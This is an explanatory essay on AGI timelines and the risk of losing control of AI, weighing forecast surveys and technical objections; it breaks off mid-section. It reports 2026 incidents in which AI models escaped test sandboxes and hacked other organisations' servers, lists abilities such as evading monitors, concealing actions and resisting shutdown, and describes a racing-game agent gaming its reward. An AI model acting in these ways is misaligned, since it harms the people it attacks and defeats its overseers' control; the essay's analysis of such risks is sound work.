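# Why many AI researchers doubt near-term artificial general intelligence while still worrying about loss of control

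## Two separate questions: when AGI will arrive and whether AI can be controlled

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Researchers disagree about when it will arrive, and a few think the concept is too muddled to have an arrival date. They also disagree about whether people could lose control of AI, meaning that AI systems would act in ways nobody can stop or correct. Many researchers doubt that AGI is near but think a loss of control is possible, though they reject the film scenario in which a machine becomes conscious and declares war. Public debate often overlooks this position because it treats the two questions as a single dispute between believers and sceptics.

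### What the words mean

AGI has no agreed test. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, an explainer for the Associated Press, calls it "a loosely defined term". Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which introduces interviews from December 2025 with people who work on AI safety, calls it "a slippery concept". Superintelligence is a further step, AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all intellectual work. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) sets out the usual account of how AGI would lead to superintelligence. In this account, called recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better.

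A timeline is a person's forecast of when AGI will arrive, best stated as the probability that it will arrive by given years (say, 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2045). Below, "near" means within about ten years of the date a statement was made.

Loss of control has something closer to a standard definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by Bengio and colleagues, more than 100 experts in all, uses the term for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear path to regaining it. A fuller wording from the same review, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts, is that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The difference matters because people can plan for a recovery that is costly but possible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models describes what people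 would lose as the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", in a passage that *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces. Loss of control can also happen without conflict. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases where people passively give control away, as well as cases where AI systems actively undermine the measures meant to contain them.

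Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system as they intend, such as a criminal who gets its help in making a pathogen. The system stays under human control, but the wrong person controls it. Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intended. Brookings gives the example of an agent (an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal with little human direction) in a computer racing game. Its developers rewarded it for points, expecting it to win races, but it learned to drive in circles collecting points and never finish. The agent was misaligned but still under control, because anybody could have switched it off. Misalignment becomes loss of control only when switching the system off is no longer practical.

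In the *Terminator* films, which began in 1984, the US military puts a computer called Skynet in charge of strategic defence. Skynet becomes self-aware, and its operators panic and try to shut it down. It starts a nuclear war, then builds machines to hunt the survivors.

### Why an answer to one question leaves the other open

The claim that AGI is not near is about how fast engineers will make progress, while the claim that AI will not escape control is about whether people can direct and correct what the engineers make. Either can be true while the other is false. AGI could arrive in 2029 and do what its operators want because alignment (getting a system to pursue what people intend) turned out to be easy, or it could arrive in 2070 and be uncontrollable. Loss of control could also, in principle, happen without AGI, since its definition refers only to general-purpose AI systems. Axios'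 *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists five things a system would have to get much better at: planning far ahead without human help, concealing what it does, evading the people who monitor it, getting into important real-world systems, and resisting attempts to switch it off. A system could be good at all five and still be poor at other tasks, such as writing novels.

Timelines still bear on how worried a person should be about a given decade. For the part of the risk that comes from AGI, the arithmetic is

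$$P(\text{loss of control by 2036}) = P(\text{AGI by 2036}) \times P(\text{loss of control by 2036} \mid \text{AGI by 2036}).$$

Take two invented researchers. One gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2036 and thinks that, if it does, people have a 15% chance of losing control of it by then. That comes to 3%. The other is 90% confident of AGI by 2036 but puts the risk, given AGI, at 1%, which comes to 0.9%. The researcher with the longer timeline is over three times as worried about the same ten years. (The two factors are not quite separate in practice, because a later arrival leaves more time for research on alignment. That is a link of evidence, though, and not of logic.)

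People still conflate the two questions. Obsolete recounts that after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the notion of imminent AGI was "now effectively proven wrong", and David Sacks, the administration's AI czar, declared that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". A disappointing model is some evidence against short timelines, but it is hardly evidence that people could control a better one. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has warned about control for years, told Obsolete that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". In 2016, he and a co-author reminded a critic in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* explicitly does not assume that a breakthrough is close.

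### The four combinations

Crossing the two questions gives four positions, each with a recent statement by somebody who holds it or comes near to it:

- Near and worried: in September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of seizing the internet, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was resigning from Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction from AI over ten years at 10% (Veiga reports both).
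- Near and unworried: in 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told a podcast that AGI had already arrived, according to R&D World.
- Far and worried: in September 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed a forecast of superhuman AI by the end of 2027 (Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*), and a week later he wrote of "many real risks" from AI (Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*).
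- Far and unworried: in October 2026 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, professed "zero concerns" about human extinction, in the words of Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

Some people fit these positions better than others. Amodei fits his well on both questions, and in March 2025 *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) quoted him as expecting AGI perhaps "as early as 2026". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has moved towards the same position. He said in September 2026 that a year earlier he had not thought the field was on a short path to superintelligence, but "Now I think it may happen". Marcus, who quotes the remark, doubts that Altman's view has changed much, since thirteen months before making it Altman was already comparing GPT-5 to a person with a doctorate.

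Huang is a weak example of someone who expects AI well beyond human ability within ten years and sees no difficulty in controlling it. The AGI he had in mind was an agent that builds a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Few people would worry about an agent like that, but it is not what most people mean by AGI, and his remark did not address control. The so-called accelerationists, who want AI to move faster, are the obvious group in which to look for a better example, but Krishnan, in the remark quoted above, was arguing from the premise that AGI is *not* imminent, so on that evidence he belongs with LeCun.

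Marcus's doubts about a 2027 date do not by themselves imply a long timeline. He counts as expecting one because he thinks large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, will probably never deliver the revolution their developers promised, which means that something else has to come first. His worry is partly about misuse and partly about loss of control. In *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, published in July 2025, he raised his estimate of the chance of human extinction from almost nothing to about 3%, having long thought a lesser catastrophe likely. He wrote that he mainly feared bad actors, and that he had changed his mind because of the prospect of a powerful and reckless person, by which he meant Elon Musk, with poor control over his own AI. Brookings' commentary from the same month is a clearer but milder example. It treats AGI as remote and other harms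 as more urgent, but still concludes that building AGI before anyone has made headway on misalignment would be extremely risky.

Of these researchers, LeCun takes the firmest position. According to Capacity, he concluded in a May 2026 interview that human-level AI is not coming any time soon. In Seoul that October, he called an AI takeover science fiction and argued that AI improves gradually, field by field, so no superhuman system will appear all at once and rule people (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

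### Three kinds of doubt about AGI

LeCun, Marcus and others like them all get the label "sceptic", which covers at least three separate doubts.

Some think that AGI is impossible or that the term is too ill-defined to argue about. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is "a science-fiction term", and complained that the industry had moved from "AI" to "AGI" to "superintelligence" as each term lost its appeal. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, whose view Brookings summarises, holds that general intelligence presupposes sentience and that nothing inside an LLM could support experience. Benchmark scores cannot refute either view. But neither objection does much to settle the question of control, because a system that feels nothing could still fail to stop when told to. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who express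 extreme worry about AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also avoid the term AGI because people disagree so much about it, according to a Lawfare review.

Others accept that AGI is possible but think it is distant. Kristian Kersting, of the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield in March 2025 that computers would need "a long time, if ever" to match human intelligence. He understood fears about control but was far more concerned about present harms such as discrimination. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, who has worked at OpenAI and Tesla, said AGI was a decade away. In *the last few months have been devastating*, Marcus counts that remark as a blow to the optimists. Ten years is the outer limit of "near" as defined above, which shows how far expectations have shifted. Fast progress weakens this kind of doubt the most, because it is only a forecast about timing.

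The remaining objection is that LLMs will not lead to AGI, however large they get. Most AI researchers in a 2025 survey thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to be enough. LeCun told an audience in April 2026 that machines will need a new approach to reach human-like intelligence, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). Doubts about the method don't strictly imply a date for AGI, because somebody might find a new approach next year. LeCun has founded a company to look for one.

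LeCun and Marcus both doubt that LLMs will lead to AGI, but they reach opposite conclusions about control. "You can't really align them", Marcus said of LLMs in December 2025 (Axios, *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, 2025). He sees their weakness as part of the danger, because companies and armies are installing them anyway. LeCun argued in Seoul that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers, and that with proper standards AI is safer to develop than a jet aircraft. They disagree about whether training can make LLMs dependable, and that disagreement doesn't depend on when AGI will arrive.

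### An old worry, and where it stands in December 2026

The worry about control is much older than any real prospect of AGI. In a 1951 lecture, when only a handful of electronic computers existed, Alan Turing cited Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon* and predicted that machines would eventually take control. In a 1960 essay, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines would pursue objectives of their own and that people might be unable to stop them. Neither argument depended on such machines being close.

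By December 2026 AGI looks a good deal closer, after a year of very rapid progress. Even LeCun, who told his Seoul audience that current AI mostly replays what people already know, made exceptions for mathematics and software. In July 2025 a Brookings article said there was "not a shred of evidence" of AI agents nearing the level of a human technician in AI research, which nobody could write now. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told Obsolete in late 2025 that the usual estimate for AGI had shrunk from many decades to between a few years and twenty. Several people worried about loss of control had just lengthened their own forecasts a little ("Thank God we have more time", said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish), but the events of 2026 have pointed to earlier dates, and fewer people now expect AGI to take decades.

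Recent security incidents have become part of the debate about control. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI start-up, and within days Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. Meta reported a similar case in August. Veiga notes that people had disabled some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which companies test such systems. He may be right about the cause, but a leak explains only how the models got out, not why they then attacked other organisations' computers. Bengio and colleagues had judged that current systems lack the capabilities for a full loss of control, but their evidence was published before December 2025,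 months before any of these break-ins.

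## How the definition of AGI changes the forecast date

Between 2023 and 2026, groups of forecasters gave dates from 2027 to 2116 for milestones treated as AGI or something close to it. Part of that spread is real disagreement about how fast AI is improving. The rest comes from the questions, which asked about milestones of very different difficulty and, in one case, from wording that should have made almost no difference. Doubt about near-term AGI relies heavily on these surveys, so it helps to separate disagreement about AI progress from the effects of the questions.

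### What each definition requires

The most demanding definition comes from AI Impacts, a research project under Katja Grace that has surveyed AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, defines HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Every task includes wiring a house as well as drafting a contract, and excludes only tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. A companion question covers the full automation of labour, which arrives when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, AI Impacts makes the same exceptions and tells respondents to consider what is feasible, ignoring whether anyone would adopt it.

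The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) uses an easier test. LEAP is a standing panel of AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and skilled forecasters, which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed since June 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It has to do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and to cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A system that cost three times as much as an accountant could therefore count as AGI for LEAP while failing both of AI Impacts' tests. So could one that had no way to lay a brick. (A footnote to the same write-up paraphrases the bar as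 "top human performance", which is higher than the 90th percentile. Even the people who run these surveys find it hard to keep a definition still.)

In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risks, such as human extinction, surveyed leading figures in AI safety using a third definition and published answers from 59 of them. This definition describes AGI as a system, or a collection of systems, that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. Much of its wording comes from AI Impacts, including the instruction about feasibility. Its 10% allowance resembles LEAP's but applies to whole roles. A cheap, widely sold model that did 95% of the tasks in every office job superbly, but no manual work, would meet LEAP's definition. Under the summit's definition it would have fully automated no roles, because people would still have to do the other 5% of each office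 job and all of the manual jobs.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, tracks a much narrower milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it as arriving roughly when an AI company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The milestone does not require AI to be capable in other fields, such as law, nursing or plumbing.

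| Milestone | What machines must do | Who answered | Year of a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Every task, physical ones included | AI researchers, October 2023 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation, physical ones included | AI researchers, October 2023 | 2116 |
| AGI as LEAP defines it | 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Experts, April to May 2026 | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
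| AGI as put to safety leaders | More than 90% of all roles, each one completely | 59 safety leaders, February 2026 | 2033 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | The work of an AI company's researchers | AI Futures Project, November 2026 | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

Definitions alone don't explain the forecast dates, because the hardest milestones don't have the latest dates. The safety leaders' test is harder than LEAP's in most respects, yet their date is 17 years earlier, and the first two rows use nearly the same test.

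### Why two similar questions gave answers 69 years apart

According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace's team invited about 20,000 people to take its 2023 survey, everyone it could reach who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them (15%) took part. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting people with strong views about risk, and the team paid respondents and sent many reminders. The team also assigned different versions of the questions at random, which revealed a large gap between forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and for the full automation of labour. The 1,714 people asked about HLMI gave it, in aggregate, a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 774 asked about the full automation of labour gave it a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

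Logic would suggest the opposite order, if anything. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can presumably do every occupation too. In symbols, for any year *t*,

$$P(\text{full automation feasible by } t) \;\geq\; P(\text{HLMI by } t).$$

The aggregate answers break this rule by 69 years in the 2023 survey, compared with 75 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022. A respondent could object that an occupation also requires someone to coordinate its tasks and answer for the result, but coordinating is itself a task, and it is hard to see why machines would need decades longer to learn it.

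Both questions ask about feasibility and tell respondents to set adoption aside, so the gap should not reflect an expectation that companies would be slow to replace people, though some respondents may have thought about adoption anyway. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats the gap as a framing effect, meaning that people answer differently when the same question is worded differently. That is probably right, but the review misdefines HLMI as a machine that can do most human professions about as well as a typical person. That bar is far lower than the survey's, and it would make a large gap unsurprising.

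Grace and colleagues say they do not know what caused the gap, but they point out two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This may explain some of the gap, but it could explain most of the 69 years only if respondents thought a catastrophe very likely. The second difference seems a more promising explanation. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an existing job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about a job that is very hard to automate will probably give a later date than someone thinking about machine intelligence in general. Researchers could test this by putting the same preliminary questions before the HLMI question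 and checking whether the 2047 forecast changes.

The forecast date also depends on how the question is asked. Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The others gave the probability that it would be reached by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For HLMI, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's within 34. Both groups were forecasting the same milestone, yet the gap between them is larger than the 13 years by which the combined HLMI forecast moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

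Both headline years are also calculated figures. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%, so quite possibly hardly anybody answered "2047". Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis for AI Impacts, stresses that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls. The problem is worse for full automation, because 2116 was 93 years away and half the respondents had mostly given probabilities for no more than 50 years ahead. Beyond that point, the forecast depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

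The surveys are still useful. The team asked almost the same questions in the same forms each time, so a change between surveys is better evidence than any single date. From 2016 to 2022, the forecast year for HLMI barely moved, from 2061 to 2060. A year later, after the launch of ChatGPT, it was 2047, and the forecast for full automation had moved 48 years earlier. The sample may also make the forecasts slightly too late, because people who took their first degree in Asia tended to expect HLMI earlier and were less likely to reply.

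AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. By then the answers were 21 months old, and at least one already looked badly wrong, as described below.

### What LEAP's median of 2050 means

LEAP's eighth survey wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. Assuming AGI does come, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The panel's superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, gave the same 80% chance and a slightly earlier year, 2047.

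It would be easy to report this as "experts expect AGI by 2050", but the 2050 applies only to the futures in which AGI arrives this century. Putting the other futures back in gives

$$0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.20 \text{ by 2039}, \qquad 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.40 \text{ by 2050}, \qquad 0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.60 \text{ by 2065}.$$

On these figures, AGI becomes more likely than not only in the late 2050s. The chance of it within ten years of the survey, which is what "near" means here, is below 20%. The respondents had already seen the models of early 2026 and were still fairly doubtful about near-term AGI, but they put its chance well above zero.

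Multiplying the medians gives only a rough estimate, because the product of two medians need not equal the median of the products. Suppose three panellists put the chance of AGI this century at 50%, 80% and 90%, and the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives this century, at 90%, 20% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each panellist's own two figures gives chances of 45%, 16% and 45% for AGI by 2050, with a median of 45%. With a real panel, the estimate could be too high or too low, and the error could be larger or smaller than in this example.

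LEAP asked for the probability that more than half of its panellists will *agree* that AGI exists, and when. This gives the forecast a clear test, but it combines a prediction about AI with a prediction about the other panellists' opinions. A panellist could be confident that AGI will exist by 2045 but expect the others to keep arguing about it until 2050. *Introducing LEAP* records that, after criticism from the blogger titotal, the Forecasting Research Institute reworded an earlier result from a similar question, which it had presented as a plain probability. The corrected version says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say, in 2030, that AI most closely matches a "rapid progress" scenario, which is different from giving that scenario a 23% chance.

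LEAP's experts put work into their answers but change their minds slowly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a median of 44 minutes per survey over the first three waves and more than 460,000 words of written reasoning. In Wave 8, the institute repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how large AI's impact will be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

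### Forecasts of 2033 and 2027

The safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 expected AGI far sooner. Their median year for a 50% chance was 2033, half of them gave a year between 2031 and 2036, and none gave a year after 2045. Their definition is close to the full automation question that produced 2116, which is 83 years later than their median. Some of that gap must come from their definition leaving out the hardest tenth of jobs, and some from progress between October 2023 and February 2026. But a good part surely comes from who was surveyed. People who think AGI is a century away seldom make a career of preventing it from going wrong, and those who do are unlikely to attend a summit on existential risk.

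Several of these respondents commented that including manual jobs had pushed their answers later, and one put the effect at one to three years. Such a small effect makes sense if AI is about to speed up its own development, because office workers, surgeons and plumbers would then all become replaceable within a few years of each other. Without that acceleration, the last few jobs could take decades to automate. Researchers therefore disagree about how much the definition of AGI matters partly because they disagree about recursive self-improvement.

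The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story in which AI automates AI research and reaches superintelligence within about three years. Many readers took the title as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. The authors later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The median can fall well after the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. In August 2026, for instance, Eli Lifland gave one milestone a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, a 50% chance by January 2030, and a 10% chance of taking until after October 2070.

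That milestone was the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain how they forecast it. Their favourite method starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies. No help at all is an uplift of 1, so they track the amount above 1 and assume that it doubles at a steady rate. If uplift is now $u_0$, doubles (above 1) every $T$ months, and has to reach $u^*$, the wait is

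$$t = T \log_2 \frac{u^* - 1}{u_0 - 1}.$$

Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates in August were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. That gives $5 \times \log_2 19 \approx 21$ months, or May 2028. (His overall median, which also draws on other methods, was November 2027. Brendan Halstead's was January 2029.)

Nobody knows the present uplift very well. A study by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, found between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because engineers who find AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff gave answers averaging about 4 in an internal survey, though they may well flatter their own product. The formula gives an arrival date for the Automated Coder of spring 2029 if the uplift is 1.2 and autumn 2027 if it is 4. These dates are close together by the standards of the AI Impacts surveys because,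 if exponential growth continues, even a large error in the present uplift moves the date by only a year or two.

The trend may not hold, and the group's own dates have moved a lot. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, because AI agents had improved at programming faster than the group expected. By August, his median was November 2027.

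In November the group revised its forecasts again. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (anything from 1.3 to 3 times was plausible), and had guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if these figures are right, the speed-up due to AI is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. All of them now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows down. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the conclusion.

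A forecast of 2027 for this milestone is consistent with a forecast of 2050 for AGI, because a company could replace its whole research staff with AI while no machine could yet rewire a house. The earliest AGI forecasts depend on automated researchers quickly inventing whatever is still missing. In 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers about a version of this argument, in which AI that does nearly all research makes technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave it about an even chance of being broadly correct.

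### How earlier forecasts have fared

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, compared a range of forecasts with what had happened over the previous 18 months. He had a stake in the result, having argued in March 2025 that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, but he also scored his own forecasts and reported some errors. According to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Developments that executives predicted within six months tended to take six to eighteen.

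Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, well above the panel's average, and AI had reached 53% a year early. Progress was also faster than expected during Wave 8 itself. METR measures AI by the longest software task a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how many hours the task takes an expert. The median expert expected the record to be 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Three days before the survey closed, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

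The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of those seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids, in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had estimated a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted it, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

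Todd attributes his errors to two causes that probably affected others too. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether this would last, so he forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new. He also misread low scores. AI progress tends to follow a curve on which a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a model that has only just begun to score may be quite close to scoring well.

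Some forecasts expected progress too soon. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February 2026 that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace their scenario had predicted. They later raised that figure to about 75%, and by August the group's estimate was 70 to 90%. AI researchers as a group have also been too hopeful, or at least came to think so. Of 18 specific tasks that AI Impacts asked about in 2016, respondents gave later dates for 15 in the more recent surveys. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

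Researchers were not as wrong about every AI milestone as they seem to have been about mathematics, so AGI dates can't all be corrected by the same factor. In December 2024, researchers expected to wait about 29 years for a mathematics result that seems to have taken less than two, which would make their estimate roughly 17 times too long. The October 2023 forecast for HLMI implied a wait of about 24 years. Dividing that by 17 would have put HLMI in early 2025, when no machine came close to doing every task.

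In mathematics and programming, unlike most work, a computer can often check whether an answer is right, so developers can train a model on enormous numbers of attempts without having a person mark them. A forecaster who greatly underestimated the speed of progress on FrontierMath might therefore still be about right on surgery or running a school. Forecasts about jobs and growth held up in the same months that forecasts about benchmarks failed, which is some evidence of a real gap between solving hard problems and doing people's work. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because firms take years to reorganise around a new technology, and most of these definitions concern what AI can do, whether or not firms are using it that way.

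Still, these kinds of forecasters have predicted progress too late on most of the measures that can be checked, so their longer forecasts are probably too late as well. LEAP's forecast of 2050 was made four months before the Navier–Stokes result, and AI Impacts' forecast of 2047 nearly three years before it. How much earlier the forecasts should be depends again on the definition. The forecasters' record is the strongest evidence against late dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose work is largely mathematics and code. It is also good evidence against a late date for LEAP's AGI, which involves no physical work. It is much weaker evidence against a late date for the full automation of labour, because none of the benchmarks on which forecasters did so badly required physical work.

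## The technical reasons for doubting that AGI is near

Researchers who doubt that AGI is near usually argue that current systems lack some ability and that extending current methods will not supply it. Six such objections recur. Results in 2026 refuted many sceptics' belief that AI could not produce new mathematics, and weakened most of the six objections to some degree. The objection that has held up best is that AI improves quickly where a computer can check the answer and slowly where nobody can.

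### Scaling current models will not be enough

An LLM learns by predicting the next piece of a text. For years developers improved LLMs mostly by using more text, more computing power and larger networks. Many researchers, including 76% of those the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed in 2025, expect this approach to stop working before it produces AGI. In late November 2026, LeCun said that training on written data alone would never produce human-level intelligence, according to Sina's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026).

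He has long backed this up with a simple calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly two megabytes a second, so the child has taken in

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2 \times 10^{6} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

through the eyes alone. That is about as much data as all the text that goes into a large model, which a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read. Text, on this view, is too thin a source to learn the world from.

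The comparison is weaker than it looks. A signal's size in bytes can be far larger than the information a learner gets from it, and one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next. Children who are born blind grow up just as intelligent on a small fraction of the data. Developers also no longer rely on text alone. They train models on images too, and then use reinforcement learning, in which models practise on problems with checkable answers and are rewarded for successful attempts. So even if LeCun is entirely right about text, he may not have shown much about the models of 2026.

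Better methods also account for much of the progress that people credit to scale. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that the training needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. Nobody has yet seen the returns diminish much. In its November study of Anthropic, METR looked for bottlenecks that would stop progress from speeding up further and observed none, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

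The majority in the 2025 survey may still have been right, since nobody reached AGI by enlarging a 2023 chatbot and probably nobody could have. But developers are changing their methods every few months, so the objection gives little reason to expect a long wait. A better reason is that, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, improvements in methods have historically depended on ever more computing power, and a shortage of electricity or capital could slow its growth. If that happens before AI can do most AI research, the later dates become much more plausible.

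### Models generalise poorly beyond their training data

A model can do very well on problems that resemble its training data and badly on problems that don't. Training rewards right answers however the model reached them, so it rewards a shortcut that works on the training data as much as real understanding, and the difference shows only when the problem changes. Marcus has made this argument since the 1990s. Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, has shown that a model that solved a puzzle can fail after small changes to it.

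In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, because a developer with enough data can train a system in almost any single skill. His ARC benchmarks therefore consist of puzzles that people can solve without preparation and that a model is unlikely to have been trained on.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest models of mid-2026, scored only 13.3% on the public part of a recent ARC test. The low score seems to support Chollet's point, although it was partly due to the official set-up, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually removed older actions from its view. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that the score rose to 38.3%, with only a sixth as much output, once the model could keep its reasoning and a summary of what it had done. This change closed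 less than a third of the gap to a perfect score, so most of the weakness still seems to lie in the model.

The evidence from science is also mixed. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Models without a reasoning stage kept producing similar ideas. Reasoning models produced more varied ones, which suggests that the narrowness was partly a fault of older designs. But no model of either kind spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis (that a suspected effect does not exist), whereas human scientists do so more freely.

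### AI can now produce new mathematics

A stronger version of the objection was that a system trained on human writing could only rearrange what people had already written. The phrase "stochastic parrots", from a 2021 paper, became shorthand for this view. Mathematics looked like the clearest test, because an open problem is one that nobody has written a proof for.

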